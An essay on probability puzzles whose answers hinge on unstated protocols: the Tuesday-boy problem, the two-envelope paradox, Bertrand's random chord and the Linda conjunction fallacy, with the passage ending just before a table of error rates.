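### A day revealed in five minutes

Isaac King posted a version on Twitter that makes the solver think about protocols. A parent of two claims to have at least one son "born on a day that I'll tell you in 5 minutes". King asks for the probability that both children are boys, first before the parent names the day and then after.

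*Practicing Bayesian Epistemology with “Two Boys” Probability Puzzles*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the chance of two boys is 1/3 both before and after the parent names a day. It can't go from 1/3 to 13/27, because it can't rise for every day the parent might name, just as prisoner A's chance couldn't rise for every name the guard might give.

Suppose the parent says "Tuesday". Among the 98 mixed families, 14 have a boy born on a Tuesday, and all of those parents would say it. Among the 49 families with two boys, one has two Tuesday boys, and that parent would say it too. In another 12, only one boy was born on a Tuesday. If their parents choose at random which boy's day to name, six of them on average say "Tuesday". That makes 7 two-boy families against 14 mixed ones, so the probability of two boys is 7/21, or 1/3.

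A commenter on the post found a second meaning in King's words. The parent may have written a particular day on a piece of paper and be claiming to have a boy born on that day. This claim is as specific as Foshee's, although the listener doesn't yet know the day. The probability is 13/27 both before and after the parent shows the paper, provided the parent chose the day without regard to the children and then checked whether a son was born on it. If the parent instead copied down a son's day of birth, the probability is 1/3. Under either meaning of King's words, learning the day doesn't change the probability.

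### Devlin's two columns

The mathematician Keith Devlin found Foshee's puzzle on Twitter and wrote about it in his April 2010 column, *Probability can bite* (Devlin, 2010). At first he thought that Tuesday was irrelevant and the answer was 1/3. The puzzle's origin at the Gardner convention made him suspicious, so he worked through the cases. He still expected an answer close to 1/3 and was astonished to get 13/27. He told readers to put their intuitions aside and trust the mathematics, provided they set the problem up correctly.

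In their letters, pure mathematicians and puzzle specialists mostly said how neat the problem was, while applied mathematicians and statisticians mostly objected to it. In the May column Devlin agreed with the statisticians about the wording. If he had asked about a man chosen at random, *given* that the man has two children and at least one is a boy born on a Tuesday, the answer would be 13/27. But he had written "I tell you I have two children", so the answer depends on why he says so and what else he might have said.

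Devlin offered two stories in which the answer is 1/2. In one, he comes from a culture where people must mention the elder child before the younger. In the other, he is out with one of his children, like Mr. Smith on his walk, and tells a friend, "Meet George, a Tuesday child." One of Devlin's correspondents supplied a story in which the answer is 13/27. A judge asks a witness under oath whether at least one of their two children is a boy born on a Tuesday, and insists on a yes or no.

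Khovanova says that Devlin corrected himself, as Gardner had, but Devlin didn't give up the puzzle. He argued that people who enjoy such problems learn to read them by a code, in which "I have two children" is a decorative way of saying "take a random family of two". The code works as long as everyone knows it. Devlin cites an exchange from a study of word problems, in which a teacher asks how much white and red paint a painter needs for a wall three times the size. A pupil whose parents run a painting company explains that a large wall needs a slightly darker mix, and the teacher replies that the lesson is about ratio, not painting. Devlin would keep such problems away from young children, who haven't learned the code, but he recommends the Tuesday puzzle for older students, who can try to write versions of it with different answers.

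### Which reading is the default?

Nobody in this dispute contests the arithmetic. Winkler, in an essay on Tanya Khovanova's blog, finds nothing mathematically wrong with saying that a random parent of two has two sons with probability 13/27, given at least one son born on a Tuesday. Downey, on the other side, agrees that if the solver conditions on a message, the model must include how someone chose that message. They disagree about a question that doesn't describe how the message was chosen.

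Downey falls back on the convention of reading a question of the form "if at least one child is a girl born on Tuesday, what are the chances that both are girls?" as a request for P(B|A), where A is a set of families that the solver can list. Downey gives four reasons for this choice. It is what the people who pose the problem intend, it matches the usual meaning of conditional probability, it makes the puzzle interesting, and resolving the apparent paradox teaches something about evidence and independence.

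Some critics reply that without a stated protocol the solver should treat everything a parent might say symmetrically, which gives 1/2. Downey accepts 1/2 as correct under that interpretation but calls the interpretation arbitrary, because other assumptions about what parents say would give almost any number.

Winkler, Gelman and Khovanova would rather leave the question open until someone supplies the missing facts. For Winkler, the answer depends on the circumstances in which the speaker would have made the remark, so a solver needs to know, for example, what a father would say if he had one son born on a Tuesday and another born on a Wednesday. He thinks anyone who had to defend a particular answer to Foshee's question would be in trouble. The answer 13/27 does fit his example of a pollster who telephones people at random and asks whether they have two children, then whether at least one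 is a boy born on a Tuesday, then whether both are boys. Gelman changed his mind in a postscript to his own solution, concluding that the solver should condition on Foshee having *said* he had a Tuesday boy and therefore needs a model of what Foshee might say. Gelman dislikes such puzzles because they hide some of their most important parts.

Downey and Winkler disagree less than they seem to, because they start from different wordings. Downey asks about "a family with two children", and nobody in the question makes a statement. Winkler also thinks it reasonable to read such a question as a plain conditional probability, and gives 1/3 for the version without the weekday. Winkler calls the puzzle highly ambiguous only when the information comes from a parent's statement. A commenter on Winkler's essay is stricter, and holds that even "given that at least one is a boy" leaves unclear which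 families could have come up. The commenter wants the puzzle to state that somebody chose the family from those with at least one boy.

Foshee's question is the hard case because a father is speaking about his own children. Downey's appeal to intention fits it, since according to a report that Outside the Beltway quotes, Foshee meant to ask what proportion of such families have two boys, and the answer to that is 13/27. For a bet on Foshee's own family, the event reading gives the right odds only if a father with a Tuesday son is equally likely to say so whatever his other child is. This assumption is harmless as a convention for exercises, but as a description of how fathers talk it is at least as arbitrary as the symmetrical rule that Downey rejects. It requires a father with a Tuesday son and a Thursday daughter to mention the son as reliably as a father of two Tuesday sons would mention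 having one.

The convention therefore settles what to write in an exam, but the answer, 48%, is only the share of two-boy families among families with a Tuesday boy. A person who hears a father mention his Tuesday boy should not necessarily be 48% sure that he has another son.

### Mary's Tuesday boy

In 2025 the puzzle returned to social media with a mother in place of Foshee. Mary, a mother of two, tells you that one of her children is a boy born on a Tuesday, and you have to find the chance that the other is a girl. People argued over three answers: 50%, 66.6% and 51.8%. The last is 14/27, the share of the 27 cells that contain a girl. (To one decimal place it is really 51.9%.)

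The figure 14/27 happens to be close to a real birth statistic, which added to the confusion. In *Probability problem, please explain it to me!*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one participant considered a couple who have a boy born on a Tuesday and are expecting another baby. The participant put the chance of another boy at about 51 or 52%, because slightly more boys than girls are born. That is correct for the expected baby, but it is unrelated to 14/27, which is the chance of a girl and assumes that boys and girls are equally likely.

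The person who started the thread could follow the count but not believe it. They asked why, if the answer is 51.8% for every day of the week, it isn't 51.8% for any boy at all. Most of the early replies repeated the count, and the questioner finally accepted the mathematics but gave up on finding it intuitive. Pointing out the 42 families that appear on two weekday lists would have answered the question directly. Another participant suggested a situation in which 14/27 is natural. You need a boy born on a Tuesday for some project, so you ask a woman how many children she has, whether any are boys, and whether any of the boys were born on a Tuesday. She says yes to the last question and volunteers nothing else.

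In the popular wording, however, Mary "tells you" about the boy, so her report is part of the puzzle and the convention is harder to invoke than in Downey's question about a family. *Two-Cent Probability*, a blog post prompted by the Reddit version, proposes asking what Mary would have said if she didn't have a son born on a Tuesday. The post gives 1/2 if she would have said something different, and 14/27 if her statement simply rules that case out.

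This test is about the wrong families, those without a Tuesday son. They drop out under every protocol, because a truthful Mary without a Tuesday son can't claim to have one. In an example Todd Graves gave in a 2010 comment on Gelman's post, Foshee has instructions to mention a Tuesday son if he has one and otherwise to say whatever he wants. He would have said something different without a Tuesday son, yet the probability of two boys is 13/27.

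The answer depends on what Mary would say if she had a son born on a Tuesday and, for instance, a child born on a Thursday. If she would mention the Tuesday boy regardless of who the other child is, the chance that the other child is a girl is 14/27. If she is equally likely to describe either child, it is 1/2. If she always talks about a son, choosing at random when she has two, it is 2/3, the same as if she had never mentioned the day.

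## Two envelopes, a random chord and the meaning of "at random"

In the puzzles about families, everyone agrees on how common boys, girls and Tuesdays are, but people argue about how somebody came to mention them. The two-envelope and random-chord puzzles don't specify even the probabilities of the outcomes, and solvers tend to assume some without noticing.

### The argument for switching

Somebody puts money into two identical envelopes, twice as much in one as in the other, and shuffles them. A player picks one and, before opening it, may swap it for the other. Nothing distinguishes the envelopes, so swapping can't help. But there is an argument that it does, which Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, sets out in twelve steps. In short, let A be the amount in the player's envelope. The other envelope holds either 2A or A/2, each with probability 1/2. Its expected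 value, the average of the possible amounts weighted by their probabilities, is therefore

(1/2)(2A) + (1/2)(A/2) = 5A/4.

Swapping seems to gain the player 25% on average. By the same reasoning, the player should then swap back and go on swapping forever.

Gill traces the puzzle to a bet about neckties described by the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik. Two men agree that whoever has the more expensive tie must give it to the other. Each thinks he is equally likely to win or lose, and that he would win a tie worth more than the one he risks. Martin Gardner, who retold the story with wallets, admitted that he couldn't identify the error. People disagree about what is wrong with the argument, but hardly anyone defends its conclusion, whereas people do defend the wrong answer to Monty Hall.

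### One letter, two amounts

Call the two amounts x and 2x. If the player holds the smaller one, A is x and the other envelope holds 2A, which is 2x. If the player holds the larger one, A is 2x and the other envelope holds A/2, which is x. Both expressions are right, but A stands for x in the first term of the sum and for 2x in the second. ThatsMaths' *The Two Envelopes Fallacy* (2018) calls A a "slippery variable" for this reason. With x throughout, the other envelope is worth

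(1/2)(2x) + (1/2)(x) = 3x/2,

and the player's own envelope is worth (1/2)(x) + (1/2)(2x), which is also 3x/2. If the amounts are $50 and $100, each envelope is worth $75 on average. A swap gains $50 half the time and loses $50 the other half.

The average factor by which a swap multiplies the player's money is 5/4, because a swap doubles the money half the time and halves it the other half. In *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Ackermans (2025) accepts this calculation but rejects the decision rule that people draw from it. The doubling always happens to the smaller amount and the halving to the larger one, so an average factor above 1 does not mean that swapping gains dollars on average.

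Some calculations with ratios give the right answer. Each envelope holds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the total, which averages 1/2. The total is a safe unit because it is the same whichever envelope the player picked, unlike the amount in the player's envelope, which is twice as large if the player picked the fuller one. Ackermans credits the philosopher Anna Mahtani with a similar rule, that the unit must have the same expected value in every case, and proves a stricter version.

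The figure 5A/4 is also correct, in dollars, under another protocol. In a version by the economist Barry Nalebuff, somebody first puts money into one envelope and gives it to Ali, then tosses a coin to decide whether to put double or half that amount into a second envelope for Baba. If Ali's envelope holds $100, Baba's holds $200 or $50 with equal probability, and Ali should want to swap. In the original story, the coin decides only who gets which envelope.

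### Opening the envelope

In another version, the player looks inside the envelope before deciding whether to switch. In the example in *Let's Make a Deal* (Woodcock, 2025), the envelope contains $20. The other must hold $10 or $40, and if these are equally likely, it is worth $25 on average. The objection about the letter A no longer applies, because A is $20 in both terms of the average.

The problem is now the probability of 1/2. Once the player finds $20, two pairs of envelopes are possible, $10 with $20 or $20 with $40. The player had an even chance of picking the $20 from either pair, so finding it does not change the odds between them. The probability is 1/2 only if the person who filled the envelopes was equally likely to choose either pair, and the story contains no information about that. A swap gains $20 or loses $10, so it is worth making if the probability of the larger pair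 is above 1/3.

Woodcock rejects the $25 on the grounds that the amount in the first envelope gives no information about whether it is the larger or the smaller. That can't be the reason, because if the $20 gave no such information, the other envelope would be equally likely to hold $10 or $40, and $25 would be the correct expected value.

Gill proves that the amount must give some information. When players hold the larger amount, they have on average twice as much as when they hold the smaller one. The amount in hand therefore depends on whether it is the larger, and dependence works both ways, so the chance of holding the larger amount can't be the same for every amount. (This version of the proof assumes that the averages are finite, but Gill extends it to cases where they aren't.)

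Suppose, for example, that the smaller amount is equally likely to be $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $512. A player who sees anything from $2 to $512 has an even chance of doubling or halving it, and gains 25% on average by swapping. A player who sees $1 is certain to gain. But one time in 20 the player sees $1,024 and loses $512 by swapping, which cancels the average gains from the other 19. Always swapping therefore gains nothing on average, but a player who keeps $1,024 and swaps everything else gains an average of $25.60 per game compared with never swapping.

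Looking inside the envelope can help even a player who has no idea how the amounts were chosen. Gill describes Thomas Cover's solution to a related problem. Before looking, the player picks a random number by a method that gives every range of positive numbers some chance. The player then keeps the envelope if it holds more than that number and swaps it if it holds less. If the number falls between the two amounts, the player always gets the larger one. Otherwise the chance of getting the larger one is 1/2, as before. The player therefore gets the larger amount more than half the time, whatever the amounts are.

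### Why all amounts can't be equally likely

A player with no information might still say that all amounts are equally likely. This appeals to the principle of indifference, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Under this principle, we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we know of no reason to favor one over another. People usually use it to justify giving each face of a die a probability of 1/6.

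The principle fails here because there are infinitely many possible amounts. The argument works at $20 only if the smaller amount is as likely to be $10 as $20. It works at $40 only if the smaller amount is as likely to be $20 as $40, and so on through every doubling and halving. All these amounts must therefore be equally likely, but the probabilities in a model have to add up to 1. If each amount had a probability of one in a million, the first 1,000,001 would add up to more than 1, and any other positive probability fails in the same way. If each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero.

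Chalmers shows in *The Two-Envelope Paradox* that the same reasoning rules out equal probabilities for every range of $1. He also finds that an upper limit doesn't rescue the argument. Suppose the smaller amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $1,000, and the player sees about $100. The other envelope is then twice as likely to hold about $200 as about $50. This is because the player sees an amount within $1 of $100 either by picking the smaller amount when it lies in a $2 range around $100, or by picking the larger amount when the smaller lies in a $1 range around $50. The argument for swapping requires all doublings to be equally likely, which is different from all dollar amounts being equally likely. Gill remarks that several well-known writers confused the two.

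### Broome's example

*The two-envelope paradox* (Broome, 1995) showed that the paradox can persist even when the amounts have a genuine probability distribution. In the best-known example, the smaller amount is 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, where n can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. The smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9 and $4 with probability 4/27. Each probability is two-thirds of the one before, and they add up to 1.

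A player who sees $1 should swap, since the other envelope must hold $2. A player who sees a larger amount, a, holds either the larger half of the pair a/2 and a, or the smaller half of the pair a and 2a. The odds are 3:2 in favor of the pair with a/2. The other envelope is therefore worth

(3/5)(a/2) + (2/5)(2a) = 11a/10.

Whatever amount the player sees, swapping looks better by at least a tenth, so it seems the player could swap without looking. This time A keeps the same meaning and the probabilities are right, but the envelopes are still symmetrical.

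The explanation is that the expected amounts are infinite. The expected value of the smaller amount is 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + …, and this sum grows without limit because each term is a third larger than the last. Eleven-tenths of an infinite amount is the same infinite amount, so the numbers are consistent. Chalmers proves that when the expected amounts are finite, the average gain from always swapping is zero.

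When the possible amounts double at each step, swapping looks good at every amount if each possible value of the smaller amount is more than half as likely as the one before it. Each step then doubles the money and cuts the probability by less than half, so it adds more to the expected value than the step before, and the expected value is infinite.

Suppose we cut off Broome's distribution so that the smaller amount is never above $1,024, and scale up the remaining probabilities. Swapping is then still favorable in all but about one game in 342. In the exception, the player sees $2,048 and loses $1,024 by swapping. On average, these rare losses cancel the gains from all the other games. A player could easily play a hundred games without seeing $2,048.

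Even though the player would want to swap after seeing any amount, it doesn't follow that they should swap before looking. The overall gain from a swap would be one infinite expected value minus another, which has no definite value, so the gains for the separate amounts can't be averaged into an overall gain. The prisoner's argument by cases failed because his cases overlapped, but the amounts here don't overlap and one of them must be in the envelope.

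Chalmers came to think that the mathematical treatment had resolved only the numerical half of the paradox, and Broome also held that nobody had yet solved it satisfactorily. Clark and Shackel write in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure* that everybody agrees about the cases with an upper limit on the money, so the remaining disagreement is about the infinite ones. Gill has little patience with attempts to build a decision theory around the infinite cases. He points out that the mean is a poor guide to action when it is infinite, or when it is finite but far above nearly everything the player will ever see.

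### Which step is wrong?

Gill thinks failed arguments, like the unhappy families in Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, each fail in their own way. The argument for swapping envelopes leaves out what is being computed, so where it goes wrong depends on how a reader completes it.

| What the sum is meant to compute | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The average amount in the other envelope, before looking | The probabilities of 1/2 are right, but A has a different average value in each case |
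| The average amount in the other envelope, given that the player's holds a | The amounts 2a and a/2 are right, but the probabilities can't be 1/2 for every a |
| The same, when the player knows almost nothing about the amounts | The sum is nearly right for most amounts, but the average no longer guides the decision |
| The average factor by which a swap multiplies the money | Nothing in the sum, but the factor is irrelevant to the decision |

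Gill observes that philosophers tend to choose the average before looking, while probabilists find it natural to condition on a particular amount. He sees no way to discover which of the two the argument's author intended. He is also scathing about philosophers who work on the puzzle without elementary probability theory, saying they will "at best" "reinvent the wheel".

Ackermans takes up that challenge by restating the philosophers' versions in formal terms. One of them treats the amount in the player's envelope as a fixed but unknown number, x, so the sample space has only two outcomes: the other envelope holds 2x or x/2. The sum then does come to 1.25x. Ackermans objects that this sample space leaves out the player's uncertainty about x itself, which matters to the decision. Katz and Olin (2007), in *A Tale of Two Envelopes*, also distinguish two versions of the argument. They trace the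 error in one to a fallacy in reasoning with "if" and the error in the other to a list of cases that leaves out some possibilities.

These diagnoses conflict less than they seem to, since most of them repair different arguments. In *The Error in the Two Envelope Paradox*, Giffin (2006) says that the usual argument gives incorrect results "for the question asked", which fits the average factor particularly well. But the puzzle is no evidence that real people make this error by answering another question, because puzzle writers composed the argument as an example of bad reasoning, and there is no solver whose intentions we could check.

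### A chord drawn at random

In 1889 Joseph Bertrand, who also devised the puzzle of the three boxes, posed a problem about an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. If a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand asked how likely it is to be shorter, but later writers reversed the question. Bertrand gave three answers.

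- **1/3.** Pick one end of the chord and put a corner of the triangle there. The three corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc opposite the first corner, which is one-third of the circle.
- **1/2.** Pick a radius, then a point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius at right angles there. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius.
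- **1/4.** Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the center. That region is a circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area.

Each answer applies the principle of indifference correctly, but to a different quantity, either the position of an endpoint, the distance from the center, or the position of the midpoint. The answers conflict because making one of these quantities uniform makes the others uneven. If all distances from the center are equally likely, half of the midpoints fall in the inner circle, which has only a quarter of the area, so the midpoints are concentrated near the center.

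Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers was false, none was correct, and the question was badly posed. Many textbooks have since used his example against the principle of indifference. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that the principle requires only that turning the circle make no difference, and proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with this requirement.

### The case for 1/2

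In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Jaynes (1973) thought that Bertrand had given up too early. He imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on either.

To see what this requires, take a circle of radius 1 and let F(r) be the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the center. Draw a smaller circle of radius a around the same center. A straw crosses the smaller circle exactly when its midpoint is within a of the center, and the two chords it makes have the same midpoint. If the size of the circle makes no difference, the chords of the small circle must follow the same pattern as those of the large one, so F(ar)/F(a) = F(r). This holds only if F(r) = r^q for some positive number q. A chord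 is longer than the side of the triangle if its midpoint is within 1/2 of the center, so the answer must be

(1/2)^q.

Bertrand's 1/2 corresponds to q = 1 and his 1/4 to q = 2. The method that gives 1/3 doesn't produce a pattern of this form. If a rain of straws matched that method's chords on the large circle, about 48% of the chords the same straws made on a circle half the size would be longer than the side of its inscribed equilateral triangle.

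The value of q follows from requiring the distribution of chords to be the same wherever the circle is. Straws that point in one direction lie along parallel lines, and moving the circle slides it across them, so the lines must be spread evenly. Every distance from the center is then equally likely, which makes q equal to 1 and the answer 1/2.

Jaynes also predicted that straws tossed by hand onto a real floor would give his answer. A precise machine could toss straws to produce any answer on one circle, but a pattern other than his would differ from one circle to the next. Someone who can't aim well enough to hit the circle every time surely lacks the skill to produce such a pattern. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of the 128 chords they obtained closely matched the prediction.

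Jaynes concluded that people should apply indifference to whole problems rather than to events. If two problems differ only in something the question leaves open, they must have the same answer. He justified card players' usual assumption in the same way. Nobody says what order the cards were in before the shuffle, so the chance of a poker hand shouldn't depend on that order.

### Darts and falling sticks

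Jaynes's argument is sound for tossed straws, and the experiment supports it. It answers Bertrand's question only if tossing straws is a neutral way to restate it.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes' requirements about size, position and direction don't settle the answer, because the other two answers can be derived from them too. One of these comes from throwing a dart with a straw attached that can turn around it. Wherever the dart lands in the circle, the thrower turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves slightly, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas a tossed straw would stay where it is and the chord's midpoint would change. If the circle's position makes no difference, the darts must be spread evenly over the floor, which gives a probability of 1/4.

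To get 1/3, Drory spins a needle at the center of the circle to choose a point on the edge, then spins it again at that point to choose the chord's direction. The circle's size does not affect the angles, and its position is fixed before the first spin. Only the direction the experimenter faces at each spin is left unspecified, so every angle must be equally likely.

Drory selected chords directly without tossing straws, by standing a thin stick upright on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and in 123 of those it made a chord longer than the side of the triangle. That is 33.9%, close to 1/3, whereas Jaynes's answer of 1/2 would predict 181 or 182 such chords. Drory argues that Jaynes's straws did not confirm an abstract analysis, because the analysis was a description of the straws from the beginning.

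| Procedure | What is equally likely | Chance of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a long straw | Every distance from the center | 1/2 |
| Throwing a dart and centering the chord on it | Every area of the circle | 1/4 |
| Dropping a stick from a point on the edge | Every angle | 1/3 |

Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects to Jaynes on similar grounds. Bertrand asked about any circle. The straws link chords in different circles, since one straw can cut several circles at once, but nothing in Bertrand's question requires that link.

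Shackel is equally dissatisfied with the common reply that Bertrand's question is several questions in one. The philosopher Louis Marinoff worked out separate answers for different ways of generating chords and regarded the paradox as resolved. Shackel responds that the principle of indifference is supposed to deal with ignorance, including ignorance of how somebody drew the chord. Averaging over all the methods doesn't help, because there are many ways of weighting them, and the same paradox arises in choosing a weighting.

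That is a serious objection to the principle as a universal rule, but it gives a solver no reason to prefer one of Bertrand's numbers. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, still hold that the problem has a unique solution, provided the question is unambiguous and the solver applies indifference at the level where the random choice occurs. Bertrand left out the information needed to meet those conditions.

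Jaynes suggested presuming, as a matter of courtesy, that a problem has a definite answer until someone proves otherwise. His answer of 1/2 for the random chord depends on that presumption, much as the answer of 13/27 for the Tuesday boy depends on a convention about how to read such puzzles. Unlike that convention, Jaynes's presumption leads to a testable prediction, but only for chords made by tossing straws.

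### A letter and a phrase

Neither puzzle specifies the probability distribution needed to solve it. This is easy to miss in the envelopes puzzle because the letter A looks like a known amount, and a solver can calculate with it without asking how likely each amount was. In the chord puzzle, the words "at random" seem to specify how the chord is chosen, but they mean only that chance is involved. Gill makes the same criticism of textbooks that use the phrase in the Monty Hall problem.

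Each of Bertrand's answers is right for a procedure that somebody could carry out. But no way of filling two envelopes and then shuffling them makes the other envelope equally likely to hold double or half the amount in the one you open, whatever that amount is.

Jaynes's own method shows this. If nobody has said whether the amounts are in dollars or yen, the answer shouldn't change when we convert one currency into the other. Gill shows that the only spread of amounts that stays the same under every such conversion gives equal weight to every doubling, however small or large the amounts. As we have seen, that isn't a distribution. Jaynes's method, which gives a single answer for the straws, therefore gives none for the envelopes.

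Jaynes knew that his method had limits, and he illustrated them with a problem from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A mixture of wine and water is at least half wine. What is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? If every proportion of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But we could instead measure the ratio of water to wine, which lies between 0 and 1. The mixture is at least three-quarters wine when this ratio is at most 1/3, so if every ratio is equally likely, the answer is 1/3. Jaynes did not see how to choose between such answers, and suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no solution could satisfy every requirement.

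## Linda the bank teller and the meaning of "probable"

To solve the chord puzzle, the solver has to choose a probability distribution that Bertrand left out. The Linda problem has the same correct answer whatever probabilities the solver assigns, yet most people give the opposite answer. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether these people reason badly or use the word "probable" in an ordinary sense that the experimenters overlooked.

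### The conjunction rule

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, bright and outspoken. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

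The feminist bank teller can't be the more probable of the two. Every outcome in which Linda is a feminist bank teller is also one in which she is a bank teller, so

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller).

This is an instance of the conjunction rule: the probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability of either one. If five of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five are feminist bank tellers, and the two probabilities are equal only if all five are feminists. The rule holds whatever protocol produced the description.

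Among students with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. So did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well Linda matches their picture of each type of person, a habit they called the representativeness heuristic. When 88 other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, their average ranking nearly matched the ranking by probability (a correlation of 0.98). When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

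### Did people misread "bank teller"?

Someone who sees both statements might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, much as some people take "one of them is a boy" to mean only one. Ranking the feminist bank teller higher would then break no rule of probability. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 students to rate the probability of each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, so that nobody had to choose between them. Even so, 82% gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. They then reworded the plain statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was also an active feminist. The share fell to 57%, but only 16% gave the feminist bank teller the lower rating.

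Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, review other attempts to rule out the same misreading, which had very uneven results. In one experiment, errors fell from 75% to 21% when the bank teller was described as someone who "may or may not" be a feminist and participants had to predict Linda's life in ten years. In another, adding the option of a bank teller who is not a feminist only lowered the error rate from 80% to 77%. The psychologists Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people afterwards how they had understood "bank teller". Half of the 32 who had broken the rule had read something about feminism into it, so 26% of the whole group had broken the rule without that misreading.

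A study of doctors gives stronger evidence that the misreading isn't the main cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom above the unlikely one alone. The instructions reminded them that a patient could have several of the symptoms. Of 62 doctors asked how they had read a single symptom, 60 said they had assumed the patient could have others too.

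Training in statistics helped when the comparison was easy to see. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they had only the two critical statements to rate. Students without that training often failed to recognise the right argument when they read it. Fifty-eight of them compared an argument based on the fact that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller with one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

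### Two accounts of the wrong answer

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, explain such errors by attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Here people replace "How probable is it that Linda is a bank teller?" with "How much is she like a bank teller?" without noticing. Adding "feminist" makes the description fit Linda better, so they judge "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller", although it can't be.

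Hertwig and Gigerenzer think participants interpret the question reasonably and the experimenters misjudge the answer. Dictionaries list "plausible" and "credible" among the meanings of "probable" and related words, and a feminist bank teller makes a more credible story. Participants also assume, as people do in conversation, that a speaker gives them information for a reason. Applying the conjunction rule doesn't require Linda's description, so participants choose a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

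In both accounts, people answer a different question from the one the experimenter intended, but the translation error occurs in different places. Kahneman and Frederick hold that the conjunction rule is the right formal model and the solver fails to use it, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer hold that the experimenter chose the wrong model of what the words mean. The difference matters outside the laboratory, because a doctor who mistakes resemblance for probability may prepare for the wrong symptoms, while one who merely uses "probable" loosely may still plan sensibly.

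Tversky and Kahneman had considered a related explanation. If somebody asked what Linda is up to these days, "she's a feminist bank teller" might be a better guess than "she's a bank teller", because it is more informative and nearly as likely to be true. They doubted that participants had answered that question, since the same error appears when people estimate numbers or choose bets. They also proposed a way to tell a fallacy from a misunderstanding. After an explanation, people who had misunderstood should say that they knew the right answer all along. Most of their untrained participants didn't defend their answers, but one who accepted the rule added, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." That remark fits Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation.

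### Explaining "probable" to a foreigner

Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich to find out what people think "probable" means. Fifteen of them broke the rule. The students then explained the task to an imaginary participant who didn't know the German word for "probability". Only seven of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "percentage". Of the 15 students who had broken the rule, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

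The students explained the word after they had answered, so they may have described how they reached their answers rather than how they had first understood the question. Their most common paraphrase was "possibility", but the ranking is still wrong under that reading. If it is possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller, it is at least as possible for her to be a bank teller, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also holds in formal theories of possibility. The paraphrases aren't evidence against substitution either. Few of them mentioned similarity, but people who replace a question without noticing wouldn't be expected to report it.

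A second experiment tested the meaning of "probable" less directly. Some participants first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them less reason to read "probable" as another question about resemblance. Errors fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among participants who also had to think aloud.

This is good evidence that the conversation around a question affects how people answer it, although each group had only 22 to 24 members. The thinking-aloud protocols also show that people can have a poor reason for a ranking that fits the rule. Of the 16 people who ranked the feminist bank teller last, five mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, but another seven thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

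### Asking how many

Answers improved most when the question dropped the word "probability" and asked for a count. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women who shared Linda's features and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists, and how many were both. None of the 20 participants in one study broke the conjunction rule, and three of 23 did in another.

Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect with a health survey. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

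Counts also help people with problems about medical tests, but this doesn't show which account of Linda is right. Tversky and Kahneman think counts help people picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think they help because "how many" has only a mathematical meaning. To separate the two explanations, Hertwig and Gigerenzer kept the 200 women but said that Linda had been picked from them at random, and asked for the *probability* that she belonged to each group. Errors stayed at 67%. When they described only Linda, without saying how many women were like her, and asked how many women like her were bank tellers, errors were only 16%.

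The table shows what share of the errors remained after some of these changes. The comparisons are rough because the groups differed and because participants in the last two versions also had to give estimates, while the usual version requires a ranking.

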